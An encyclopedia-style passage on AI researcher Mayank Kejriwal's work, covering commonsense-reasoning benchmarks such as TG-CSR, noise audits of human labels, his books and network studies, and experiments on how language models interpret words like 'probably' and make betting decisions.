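DARPA's other program began in the same year, with a budget of $70 million over four years, according to the magazine article *Can Computers Learn Common Sense?*. Kejriwal explained the problem to a general audience in an essay for The Conversation, *An AI expert explains why it's hard...* (2021). In his example, someone ordering pizza for friends remembers hearing that Susie has stopped eating meat. Susie doesn't answer the phone, so the host orders a margherita instead of a pepperoni to be safe. Most people would do this without thinking, but it takes knowledge of diets, toppings, friendship and the consequences of guessing wrong.

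ISI's project in the program was MOWGLI (Multi-modal Open World Grounded Learning and Inference). It combined language models with a commonsense knowledge graph that ISI assembled from existing sources, including ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata. The graph was meant to supply detailed facts and make the answers explainable, while the language models handled the many ways of wording a question. The project's web page, USC ISI's *Common Sense Reasoning*, does not name a leader, but it lists Deborah McGuinness of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Henry Lieberman of MIT, Jure Leskovec of Stanford and Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, as collaborators.

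Kejriwal's part is clearest in the work on testing, which the same DARPA contract paid for. He did most of it with McGuinness, her Rensselaer colleagues Henrique Santos and Alice Mulvehill, and Ke Shen of ISI. They first stated their position in a comment that Kejriwal and McGuinness conceived, *Designing a strong test for measuring true common-sense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2022). The comment argues that question-and-answer tests do not capture the full complexity of common sense, and that researchers should base better tests on a theory of what common sense includes.

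### The TG-CSR benchmark

The group then built such a test, which Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*. The test, TG-CSR (Theoretically-Grounded Commonsense Reasoning), draws on a theory by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who sorted the concepts people use in everyday planning into 48 areas. The group used nine of these: time, space, physical entities, values and quantities, activities, goals, scheduling, world states and emotions. It chose the first eight largely because people had agreed well on which sentences belonged to them, and added emotions to cover at least one psychological area.

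The questions cover four situations, each with a short background story: a vacation abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning. In the camping story, Fred and Linda want to spend a week hiking in New Hampshire, and one question is how long it might take to set up a small tent. The candidate answers include five minutes, an hour and nine days. More than one answer can be right, so the system labels each question-answer pair separately as yes or no.

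The first release, about the vacation, had 331 pairs. The group published the correct answers for 158 of them and withheld the other 173 to stop developers from tuning a model to the test. It planned to give fewer examples with each later release and none with the last.

Santos and colleagues tested four versions of T0, a language model designed for tasks it had not been trained on. The best, T0++, reached an F-measure of 60.3% on the withheld pairs, compared with 79.9% for people. The others scored 15%, 8% and 0%, below the 35% for random guessing, because they answered "no" to almost every pair. If the right answer is "yes" for a quarter of the pairs, a model that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, but its F-measure is zero because it never identifies any of those pairs.

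The low scores may therefore partly reflect the yes-or-no format. When the researchers let T0++ give free-form answers, many were plausible. For example, its answer to a question about how a traveller would feel was "upset", which was not on the list but fitted well with "frustrated" and "angry". The researchers take the results as support for the claim that a theory-based test is harder for statistical models, but this support is weaker than it looks, because a model that tends to answer "no" would fail any test in this format.

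### When people disagree

The human score of 79.9% is also odd for a test of things everybody is supposed to know. The developers had argued about how to pack a suitcase and whether to bring wine to a picnic, which is illegal in many American parks, and they removed the questions they could not settle. The six people who supplied the answers all worked or studied at the two institutions, and three of them were researchers on the study, so a wider group would probably have disagreed more.

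Kejriwal next studied this disagreement in *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset* (Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), which used crowdsourcing to collect new labels for an existing set of plausible and implausible statements. He and his coauthors argued that plausibility is subjective, so a dataset needs several people's opinions on each statement and finer grades than yes or no.

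In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) used sentences from the same source, and possibly the same labels. They paid 244 online workers to judge 2,000 sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", with five workers judging each one. They then gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each level of agreement among the workers. The table adds the share of workers who sided with the majority, calculated from the votes.

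| Workers' vote | Sentences | Workers with the majority | ChatGPT with the majority | ChatGPT with the original answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 497 | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 254 | 60% | 70% | 76% |

The workers disagreed on more than a third of these very simple sentences. On the most disputed ones, ChatGPT's score changed by six points depending on which answer key the researchers used, a difference that a benchmark with a single published key would not show.

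ChatGPT's agreement with the majority fell from 95% to 70%, but the average worker's fell further. Weighted by the number of sentences at each level, ChatGPT agreed with the majority about 91% of the time and the average worker 90%, even though each worker's own vote counted towards the majority. ChatGPT's clearest errors were on the sentences that all five workers judged alike, where it was wrong about one time in twenty.

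The audit's method comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied why judges give different sentences for the same crime. Level noise is the spread in people's average answers, and is high if some people say "yes" much more readily than others. Pattern noise, in the researchers' version, measures how much disagreement varies from question to question. On TG-CSR, level noise was between 0.02 and 0.16 and pattern noise was always about 0.22 or 0.23, which means people were about equally willing to say "yes" but said it to different questions.

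Kejriwal and colleagues also conclude that a lead of three to five percentage points on such a test may mean little, because the margins of error for individual people were about that wide. The warning is sound, but the margins are that wide mainly because the test is short, not because people disagree. Anyone who gets 90% on 300 questions has a margin of about 3.4 points, whatever caused the errors. A longer test would narrow that margin even if people disagreed just as much.

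### The *Nature* comment and the history of the web

In October 2024 the same five researchers and Lieberman made the argument in *Nature*, in *Can AI have common sense?* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024). They write that large language models have reopened the debate about the limits of machine intelligence, and that the debate calls for new benchmarks of what reasoning consists of. According to the subtitle, finding out whether AI has common sense "will be key to achieving machine intelligence".

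The case for new tests rests on the group's earlier work. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by picking up accidental patterns in the wording, and a test built without a theory may leave out whole areas of common sense. A theory helps with coverage, and TG-CSR can at least show whether a model does worse on questions about time than on questions about emotions. But no theory can settle questions on which people disagree, such as whether wine belongs at a picnic. The noise audit suggests that a good test also needs to record how many people accept each answer, and to score a model more strictly where nearly everyone agrees.

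Kejriwal, McGuinness and Lieberman (2025), in *Commonsense AI in the History of the Web*, trace how researchers have tried to give computers commonsense knowledge since the 1950s. They argue that the web solved much of the problem of scale, because knowledge graphs and crowdsourcing made it possible to gather far more everyday facts than a small team of experts could write down. Commonsense research in turn influenced web applications such as intelligent agents. They add that there is still no consensus on how much common sense today's AI has.

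### Whether newer models have overtaken the tests

These tests measured models that are now old. T0++ has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and came out before ChatGPT, so its 60.3% score can't be used to judge a model from 2026. Kejriwal and colleagues wrote in the noise audit that even large language models had not exceeded 80% accuracy on TG-CSR, but their statement dates from April 2024.

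Running TG-CSR again would not settle the matter, because later models may have seen the correct answers in training, which the original release had tried to prevent. In Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023), *TG-CSR*, the group released those answers for all four situations, along with every annotator's labels. The labels were useful to anyone studying disagreement, and the noise audit depended on them.

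A newer study, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026), compared models' judgements with those of many people instead of relying on a single answer key. Most of the models fell below the human median, as do half of all people. The study's first version appeared in May 2025, so the newest models may well do better.

A model below the median may still have as much common sense, by this measure, as many people do, so the result does not show that AI lacks it. Kejriwal's narrower point, that a single answer key is a poor test of common sense, has held up well. Nguyen and colleagues' method is close to what he recommends in his noise audit.

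## Research group, books and work with language models, to 2026

Kejriwal directs the Artificial Intelligence and Complex Systems (AICS) group at ISI. A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on how its many parts interact, such as a financial network or a city during an epidemic. On its website, the group says it aims to build AI that performs well and is also robust and trustworthy, and it presents its work on novelty and common sense as a step towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle most of the tasks that people can. Its neuro-symbolic approach combines large language models with explicit symbols such as knowledge graphs and rules.

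### Students, colleagues and courses

The website does not list the group's members, but *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an April 2026 ISI news article by Ballon, identifies two of Kejriwal's doctoral students. By then, Ke Shen, who worked on the commonsense tests, had finished and was working at Amazon, while Zhisheng Tang was still a student. Navapat Nananukul, Yidan Sun and Min-Hsueh Chiu each wrote at least two papers with Kejriwal, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography, though that doesn't prove they belonged to his group. In 2021, USC gave Kejriwal an award for mentoring graduate students.

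ISI also has a Center on Knowledge Graphs, but the institute's web pages don't make clear how it relates to Kejriwal's group. The research page of ISI's AI division is a poor guide to his work. It lists Craig Knoblock and five others under knowledge graphs, but Kejriwal only under common sense. It also omits him from computational social science, although he has published on trafficking networks, emojis and vaccine hesitancy, all of which the page includes in that field.

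His teaching has focused more on data analysis. He has taught text analytics and, in autumn 2019, a course on applied predictive analytics, according to his USC Information Sciences Institute page.

The same page says that corporations and philanthropic donors have funded his research alongside DARPA, but it names no companies. ISI's staff directory lists a 2018 award from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, and a place in Yahoo's faculty research program in 2019.

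### Four books

USC credits Kejriwal with four books. The first is his dissertation, which IOS Press published in 2017. The second, *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction* (2019), is an 87-page guide to building a knowledge graph for a single subject, as DIG did for sex advertisements. It includes chapters on collecting data, querying a finished graph and using ready-made software. Springer, the publisher, recommends it to researchers looking for new ideas and to data scientists in industry.

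Kejriwal, Knoblock and Szekely (2021) wrote the most substantial of the books, *Knowledge Graphs*, a 568-page graduate textbook in MIT Press's series on machine learning. It covers the field's major approaches. All three had worked on DIG. The book came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and language models can now do some of the fact extraction that once needed specially trained programs.

Kejriwal wrote the fourth, *Artificial Intelligence for Industries of the Future* (2023), for a Springer series on business and finance. It is about companies other than Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the four that have traditionally produced and used most advanced AI. Its six chapters begin with an introduction and the costs of adopting AI, then cover ethics, policy and what may come next.

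### Doctors and offshore companies

In October 2023 Kejriwal and five co-authors described a search engine that uses a knowledge graph to help people find doctors and healthcare locations. The problem is somewhat like the one DIG addressed. A patient may search for a "heart doctor" in a particular neighbourhood, for example, while the right doctor's record lists "cardiologist" and only a zip code. One of the co-authors, Faizan Javed, had worked with Kejriwal since 2015, when they published a method for removing duplicates from knowledge bases.

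The group's work on complex systems includes illicit finance. In 2020 Kejriwal and Akarsh Dang published a study of the networks exposed by the Panama Papers, documents leaked from a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. Researchers treat the companies and the people behind them as nodes in such a network, and study the overall pattern of links instead of investigating one company at a time. This can reveal important middlemen even when the network contains no records of payments, although USC Viterbi described the research as a study of how secretive offshore networks move money. In a 2023 paper, Chiu and Kejriwal studied payments directly by modelling flows of Bitcoin transactions.

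In other network research, Kejriwal and Yuesheng Luo looked for a link between the complexity of trade networks and global economic output, and the group has modelled the financing of political campaigns.

### The turn to language models

In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Kejriwal and Shen released a paper on whether language models trained on one commonsense test generalise. By 2023 he was also applying ChatGPT to entity resolution, the subject of his dissertation. With Khanin Sisaengsuwanchai and Nananukul, he tested how the wording of a prompt affects the model's performance at this task when it has no labelled examples. He and Nananukul then proposed HALO, an ontology (a formal scheme of categories) for describing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

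An earlier study with Tang, *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (2022), tested whether models make rational decisions. In decision theory, a rational bettor chooses the option with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value)

If a coin pays $3 for heads and nothing for tails, and a toss costs $1, the expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the bet is worth taking.

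The questions in the study were simpler. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Kejriwal gave the example of a coin toss that wins you a diamond on heads and loses you a car on tails. Models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, chose tails about half the time when asked which they would take. Both sides are equally likely, so the question tests only whether the model chooses a gain over a loss.

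The models improved after training on a small set of examples. Kejriwal told Anderson in *Putting the Rational Thinking Skills of Language Models to the Test* that they scored more than 80% on items they had not seen before. The scoring was lenient, because a model succeeded if it chose any reasonably good option, even if a better one was available.

Scores then fell when the researchers replaced the coin with dice or cards, although the odds and the right decision stayed the same. Kejriwal put the drop at 15 to 20% when he spoke to Anderson and at more than 25% in his own article. The two figures may describe roughly the same result, because a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points but a quarter of the original score.

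He concluded that a model could learn to make rational decisions without understanding the general principles. There may be a simpler explanation. Anderson writes that the training questions associated the valuable item with heads and the cheap one with tails. If they always did, a model could have learned little more than to answer "heads", which would not help with dice. On either explanation, the result is evidence against these models having learned a general rule, but it provides little evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

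### What "probably" means to a model

Kejriwal's best-known language-model study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), examined whether AI models and people attach the same probabilities to words such as "probably" and "unlikely". It later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, began the systematic study of these words because readers of intelligence reports might interpret them differently.

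The researchers took 17 words and phrases from an existing survey of 123 people and put them into sentences, making 776 prompts in English. In one prompt, they gave the model the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable that was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two smaller Llama models from Meta, and ERNIE-4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text.

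GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4's on 12. In an article on the published version, Ballon reports 13 of 17 but does not say which model. The table shows how far GPT-4's median answer was from the human median for the eight expressions that Tang and colleagues discuss most fully.

| Expression | Gap between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|
| Likely | 15 percentage points |
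| Probable, unlikely, we doubt, little chance | 10 points each |
| Almost certain, highly likely, about even | 0 points |

People took "likely" to mean about 65%, while GPT-4 put it at about 80%. GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people's estimates than the more capable GPT-4. The Llama models were often further away.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. The survey was about the words themselves, but in the prompts the researchers asked the models how probable an event was. Most of the short sentences describe things that are usually true, such as a museum getting crowded on weekends or a charity gala raising significant funds. A model that has learned this could reasonably give a higher number than the word "likely" alone would suggest.

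The spread of the answers is also hard to compare, because the human figures come from 123 people, while each model's main figures come from its answers to 15 different sentences. The human answers may vary because people understand a word differently, whereas a model's answers may vary because the sentences differ. The medians are therefore more informative than the number of expressions that differed.

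In his article on the research, *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) writes that changing "he" to "she" often made a model's estimates more rigid, because of biases in its training data. The 2024 version of the paper does not support this. Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between "he" and "she". The one exception they mention, GPT-4's estimates for "probably", had the same median for both and a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

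Ballon more accurately reports that the answers varied less when a sentence contained either pronoun. Even this difference may have little to do with gender, because the sentences with pronouns were all about everyday habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones ranged from military airfields to art exhibitions. To isolate the effect of the pronoun, the researchers would have had to change only the pronoun in each sentence.

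Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The gaps for "we doubt" are probably due more to translation than to attitudes to risk, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

These experiments tested how models interpret words, but the dangers Kejriwal describes mostly arise when a model chooses them. A second experiment, on GPT-4 alone, tested that choice more directly. The researchers gave it 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with a phrase such as "is likely to be" or "is maybe". In one example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, so the next has about a 60% chance of being below 99. "Likely" and "maybe" are both defensible here, so the researchers measured whether GPT-4's choices were consistent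 with each other and with the data.

GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures. One measure checked that its wording did not move in the wrong direction as the probability rose. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on this measure, but only because it kept giving the same answer, and its score fell steeply on a stricter version that did not allow this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step clearly helped on only one of the four measures, and the effect was small.

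GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent evidence is more reassuring. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study by another group, compared a range of models with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models ranked the probability words correctly, agreed with people at the extremes and varied most on "possible", which people also find hard to quantify. This is compatible with Kejriwal's result, because a model can correctly rank "likely" above "about even" and still rate "likely" 15 points too high.

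### Writing for the public and the AAAS award

The Conversation first published Kejriwal's article on "probably", and Fortune (2026) ran it in February. In it he calls the mismatch between how models and people use such words "a fundamental challenge for AI safety and human-AI interaction". His example is a doctor whose AI assistant describes a side effect as "unlikely". If the model uses that word for a higher probability than the doctor assumes, the doctor may make the wrong decision.

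"Fundamental" is too strong a word for a problem that a system could often avoid by giving a number. Kejriwal told Ballon that an AI should ask what the user means "or at least signal how it is interpreting the word". That would be easy, and it would also help when two people understand a word differently.

In his other public writing, Kejriwal also describes the main risk as people trusting a model too much. He wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that large language models "don't actually think", and that people treat them as though they do because the models write so fluently. He wanted humans to guide, review and edit the models' output, especially when the stakes are high.

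In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence for Industries of the Future*, he also warns that public excitement exposes the field to speculation "that is not always supported by the evidence", though he grants that speculation can inspire people and prepare them for what is coming. By 2026 he was asking how far AI agents could "become the equivalent of scientists", as he told the university's student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, for its article *USC researchers find communication gap between AI and humans*. His worry about the word "probably" applies there too, because an AI scientist would have to describe its data in words without misleading anyone.

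His honours for work outside trafficking research include the Mike Sargeant Early Career Medal from the IET, a British engineering institution, according to GAHTS. In March 2021 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) named him a finalist for its Early Career Award for Public Engagement with Science. USC Viterbi reported that he was the first USC faculty member recognised in the award's 11-year history.

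Kejriwal and USC colleagues visited a men's prison in Chino, California, where he demonstrated his AI research and recommended online coding resources that might help inmates find work after their release. In 2017 he mentored students at a weekend hackathon at Cornell Tech, where they designed tools against trafficking and presented them to New York's district attorney.
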